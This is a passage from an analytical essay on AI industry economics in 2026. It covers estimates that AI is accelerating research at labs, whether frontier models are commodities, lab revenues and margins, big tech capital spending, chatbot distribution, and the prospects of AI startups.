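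If that is right, the effect on researchers must be far larger than a doubling. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, calculated the effect in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better methods and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and experimental compute stays on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra put the present figure at about ten times, because researchers find the easy ideas first and later ones take more work.

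By the same reasoning, two things could slow the loop down. Good ideas get harder to find, so AI has to keep adding more help just to hold the faster pace. Experiments also need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that a lab with faster researchers would buy more computing power for their experiments, and that counting this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below half. In Tadepalli's formula, progress in methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Suppose methods are improving 2.5 times as fast. With no extra experimental compute, labour must have risen 5.3-fold. If that compute has doubled relative to its old path, a threefold rise is enough. The more of the acceleration comes from chips, the more of it a rival can match by spending money.

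METR's figures measure one lab's speed over time, and they don't show that it is leaving the others behind. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The drop could mean that Anthropic was accelerating more than its competitors, but METR suggested that the index may instead have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. Outsiders also can't check the reasons for crediting AI, because Anthropic redacted them, along with the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

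Even if every lab speeds up equally, the gap between their models can grow. If a rival always stays six months behind the leader while the pace of progress doubles for both, it will still match every level the leader reached. But six months will contain as much progress as a year did before, so customers comparing the two models on the same day would see twice the gap.

No such gap had appeared in public by late November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra equalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch index and trailed it by three points on another. Released models looked about as close as Evans had found them in February. But a lab may be further ahead in-house than its products suggest, and its rivals can't distil a model they can't query. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that the public models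 alone could be explained by a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, and that the steady acceleration shows up only when Anthropic's internal models are included.

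## Have the strongest tech companies become stronger?

If customers can't tell the leading models apart, competition should push prices towards the cost of supply, and the labs should keep little of the money. Evans has held roughly this view since at least May 2025, when he called models commodities "for now" in his slides. A year later, Evans (2026) wrote in *AI eats the world* that "so far, models do seem to be commodities", at least for most general and consumer use. He expected models to become infrastructure and innovation to move to the products built on them, but he added that "these might be the wrong answers, but hopefully they're the right questions". In *Presentations*, Evans lists a successor, *AI Questions*, which he gave at the Slush conference in Helsinki in November 2026.

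### Prices and profits

Benchmarks still supported him that month, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's best released models had nearly equal scores. But a benchmark index averages many tasks, so it can hide differences that may matter to a customer who buys a model mainly to write software.

According to Evans's May slides, models become 50 to 100 times more efficient to run each year, so an answer that takes a dollar of computing today would take one or two cents for the same answer a year later. If a lab passed all of those savings on to its customers, they would have to buy 50 to 100 times as much to keep its revenue from falling, unless they moved to newer, more expensive models.

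Open-weight models also hold prices down, because a company that thinks a lab charges too much can run a free model on rented computers. Lorica (2026), in *The AI Boom Is Impressive. Can It Last?*, discusses risks in Anthropic's share prospectus, including competition from open-weight models and the company's dependence on coding.

Even so, the labs' revenue has soared. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled to $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The two companies have counted revenue differently. Evans's chart labels OpenAI's figures net and Anthropic's gross, and a gross figure can include money that a reseller keeps.

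Profit margins are a better test of the commodity claim than fast growth, since companies that sell a commodity such as oil can also have enormous sales. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter. Excluding stock-based pay and charges for matching employees' donations, its margin was 15%, down from 19% in the previous quarter. OpenAI's operating loss was about $10.9 billion, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026), so it spent more than two dollars for every dollar it took in. Neither company earns the high margins of a traditional software business. But their costs include developing the next model, so these figures understate what they make on each answer they sell.

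Price competition had begun to affect AI companies' financial results. The Straits Times credited OpenAI's recovery partly to "aggressive price cuts". Anthropic disclosed that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts had cost it about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. Its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, about a tenth less than the roughly $6 billion it would have gained without those reductions.

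Evans attributes the revenue figures to demand outrunning supply. During a shortage, the labs can charge according to what an answer is worth to the customer, but he thinks they are unlikely to keep that power. He compares them with mobile networks in 2010, when smartphones flooded them with traffic. Operators eventually settled on flat monthly prices with data caps. Mobile networks became a trillion-dollar industry, but other companies built the services people used on them and captured the value.

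Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, confirmed the shortage in October, saying "we still have demand that exceeds supply", as quoted by Chittum (2026) in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. The shortage may last for years, because data centres need electricity as well as chips. Evans (2025) pointed out in *AI Eats the World* that US power demand was growing by about 2% a year, that AI might add another percentage point, and that the extra capacity is hard to build quickly.

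But the labs don't keep all the profit from the shortage, because they are short of computing power themselves. Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on capacity bought under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. Much of what customers pay a lab therefore goes to the companies that own the data centres and make the chips. So even if models turn out to be a commodity, the strongest tech companies could still gain by selling computing power to the labs.

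### The cost of staying in the race

Evans left the cost of computing out of his December 2018 essay, but by 2026 it was central to his account. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, he put the big four cloud companies' 2025 infrastructure spending at about $400 billion, and his May slides showed $700 billion planned for 2026. For comparison, the world's telecoms companies invest about $300 billion a year, and oil and gas companies about $1 trillion.

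The plans have grown since. The table shows capital expenditure (capex), here mostly on data centres and chips. The figures come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), except Microsoft's spending for the quarter, which Chittum reports.

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January ($bn) | Plan for 2026, as of October ($bn) | Spent July–September ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 78.7 |
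| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 51.4 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more | 170 | 45.2 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 34.9 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 | 210.2 |

Not all of this is for AI. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's third-quarter spending, and Amazon also spends money on warehouses. But the four companies together spent 84% more than a year earlier, and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

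Evans uses chip-making as a model for where this might lead. Moore's law held that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, and Rock's law held that the cost of a leading chip factory doubled every four years. Each transistor got cheaper, but staying in the business got more expensive.

Suppose an industry can afford 24 leading factories, its investment budget grows by 5% a year, and the cost of a factory doubles every four years. After twenty years, the budget is about 2.7 times as large but a factory costs 32 times as much, so the industry can afford only two, even without a network effect to drive the others out. Evans notes that the number of companies making cutting-edge chips fell from dozens to one, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and that airliner manufacturing similarly narrowed to Boeing and Airbus.

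He offered this as a possibility. He also thought the industry might end up with a huge number of models of all sizes, some running free on people's own devices, and then it would make as little sense to talk about an oligopoly in models as in SQL. The forecast also depends on costs rising faster than the market, which hasn't clearly happened yet, since Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than any company's capex.

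Rising costs should favour companies that can pay for data centres with money from existing businesses, such as Google's search and Amazon's shops. That advantage is shrinking as the bills grow. The big four's combined free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs and capex, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Gerut (2026) reports in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, sold $84.8 billion of shares in June to help fund construction.

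Anthropic then raised almost as much, taking in $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That beat the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June. Frontier models cost too much for nearly every startup, but so far the two that investors like best have been able to pay for them.

Evans counters that winning the spending race may not bring much power. TSMC has a near-monopoly on the most advanced chips, but while "people built Windows apps, web services and iPhone apps", nobody builds TSMC apps. TSMC can charge chip designers high prices, but it has no say over which apps succeed. A lab that survived the race might be in the same position, selling something essential to companies that make their money elsewhere.

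The comparison with TSMC fits a lab with nothing else to sell better than it fits Google. TSMC doesn't make phones, whereas Google can use its models in its own search engine, phone operating system and cloud business. Evans himself wrote that some of the survivors would use their models to power "much more differentiated businesses". Those companies could sell access to their models at cost and still do well, while an independent lab would struggle to match the price.

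### Chatbots and browsers

Distribution is a company's existing means of putting a product in front of customers, such as a search page or an operating system. It matters most when products are hard to tell apart. Evans argued in February 2026 that chatbots had become hard to tell apart, and he cited rapid gains in market share by Google's Gemini and Meta AI. People in the industry had dismissed Meta's Llama 4 model as a fiasco, but Meta's numbers seemed good anyway, because the company could promote its chatbot to people already using its apps.

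Many people therefore compared ChatGPT to Netscape, the early web browser that lost its market after Microsoft used its own distribution to push a rival browser. Evans thought chatbots and browsers had the same weakness, because each is "just an input box and an output box". Companies can improve the engine behind the box but can do little to make the box itself different. He wrote that the last successful new ideas in browsers were tabs and merging the search box with the address bar.

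Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, took a different view in mid-2025. In *Checking In on AI and the Big Five*, he judged that ChatGPT had won the consumer market and was more likely to extend its dominance than lose it. Evidence since then gives more support to Evans. *Alphabet盘后跌超9% ，三季度营收利润不及预期，云收入同比增长103%* (罗, 2026) reports that Alphabet said in October 2026 that the Gemini app had reached a billion users. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in May. The two counts may not measure the same thing, but ChatGPT now has a major competitor.

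Distribution has limits, though. Thompson observed that Bing had gained little if any ground by adding AI, even with Microsoft behind it. Companies choosing a model for their programmers also evidently don't just take a preinstalled one. Anthropic, which Evans described in February as having "close to zero consumer awareness", reported more revenue than OpenAI in the third quarter.

Evans also noted that Microsoft won the browser war, but that winning turned out not to matter because other companies built the websites where people spent their time and money. If chatbots go the same way, Google's gains with Gemini may matter less than they seem to now.

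### Company by company

Google's results show most clearly which kind of advantage has increased revenue. Its cloud revenue, which comes from renting out computing and software, more than doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter. Revenue from search, the business with the strongest data network effect, grew by 12% to $63.4 billion. Search growth had slowed from 19% in the first quarter and 17% in the second. In dollars, cloud added about $15.6 billion over the year and search about $6.8 billion. Cloud was also very profitable, with a margin of 36.2%.

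Google's biggest gain therefore came from data centres and chips, while some investors feared that AI was taking business from search. Thompson had called chatbots "disruptive" to search and listed weaker data feedback loops as a risk to the company. But he rated Google's data the best of the five incumbents he assessed. Its video generator can learn from YouTube, and no website can block the crawler that Google uses to index the web without losing visitors it needs. Evans's account mostly leaves out this data advantage in building general models, which comes partly from Google's distribution. Nobody has shown how much of Gemini's quality, or of the cloud growth, comes from this data.

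Microsoft's gains owe even less to data. Revenue at Azure, its cloud business, grew by 48% to $33.2 billion in the quarter, although in February Evans had listed Microsoft among the companies without a competitive frontier model. Thompson attributed Microsoft's strength to its infrastructure, its distribution, including Windows and Microsoft 365, and its right to sell OpenAI's models through Azure. He was less impressed with Microsoft's own AI products. Startups such as Cursor had overtaken its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, even though Microsoft had entered the market early.

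Amazon was in a similar position in 2025, when Thompson rated its own models "poor" but became more optimistic about the company because AI would increase the use of AWS. Amazon now says that AWS can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. This is the company's own forecast, and the cost of pursuing that growth already shows in its free cash flow, which fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year.

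Meta is harder to judge because, as Thompson pointed out, it has no large cloud business that could rent out its data centres. Its return has to come from better advertising or new products. In October it admitted that Muse, its new AI, was very expensive to run, and predicted that a tenfold improvement in efficiency over the next year would make it profitable once the revenue arrived. Meta has plenty of distribution and capital, but it hasn't yet shown that they will make Muse profitable.

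Apple, by contrast, stayed out of the spending race. Thompson described its infrastructure as minimal and said it had no frontier model, but he didn't think AI threatened its main business, because people use chatbots on iPhones. Apple could benefit from AI as long as the phone remains the device people use it on. Thompson worried that AI would create the conditions for whatever replaces the phone.

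Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, gains whichever lab wins. Evans's May slides showed demand so strong that Nvidia couldn't keep up, partly because TSMC couldn't expand fast enough. Nvidia's advantage is in chips, and its biggest customers would like to weaken that advantage. Google designs its own AI chips and has begun building up stock to sell to others. Thompson also thought that China might turn both chips and models into commodities. In that case the other big tech companies would benefit most, and Nvidia would lose.

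But two newcomers have also risen. Anthropic did not exist in 2018, and OpenAI was then a small non-profit research lab. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). OpenAI was raising money that month at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Both companies rose without a private store of customers' data, which is the best evidence against the original fear.

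Much of the labs' money still goes to the incumbents. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Williams (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that Amazon and Google are among the companies it will pay. Anthropic will need annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to cover the cost. The suppliers will prosper if the labs do, but they will be left with data centres that lack the expected customers if the labs can't pay.

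Investors were worried about that risk in the autumn of 2026, when shares tied to AI fell. Alphabet lost almost 13%, or about $500 billion, on the day after its results, and Amazon fell by roughly 7%. Weak search and advertising sales and the cost of building contributed to the falls. OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, the same as two months before, and was running nearly 20% below its projections for the quarter, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

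AI has strengthened Google, Microsoft and Amazon in one sense: they are selling far more computing than they were a year ago. But their businesses used to need little capital and now need a great deal, and they won't know for years whether the investment was worth it.

### The "AI" startups that did not disappear

Evans's own slides count against his December 2018 prediction that there would soon be no "AI" startups. A chart in the May 2026 set divides the startups backed by Y Combinator, the Californian startup programme, into "AI" and "Other" up to the summer of 2025. Its caption refers to a "coming wave of AI startups". Evans, founders and investors were all still using the label almost seven years after his prediction.

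Evans was closer to right about what the companies would do. The caption describes them taking individual uses away from Google, Excel, email, Oracle and even ChatGPT, much as he had expected legal software and factory analysis companies to do with machine learning.

In *AI, tools and transformation* (September 2026), Evans explains why he still expects many such companies even when anyone can ask a model to write a program. Writing the code was seldom the hard part. Somebody has to notice that a task could be done differently, but a good divorce lawyer spends the day thinking about clients rather than software. Then hundreds of people in several departments may have to change how they work, and getting them to do so can take an 18-month sales process. Carta, a $4 billion company, manages what Evans calls one spreadsheet for the finance chief, which any of its customers could have built in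 Excel.
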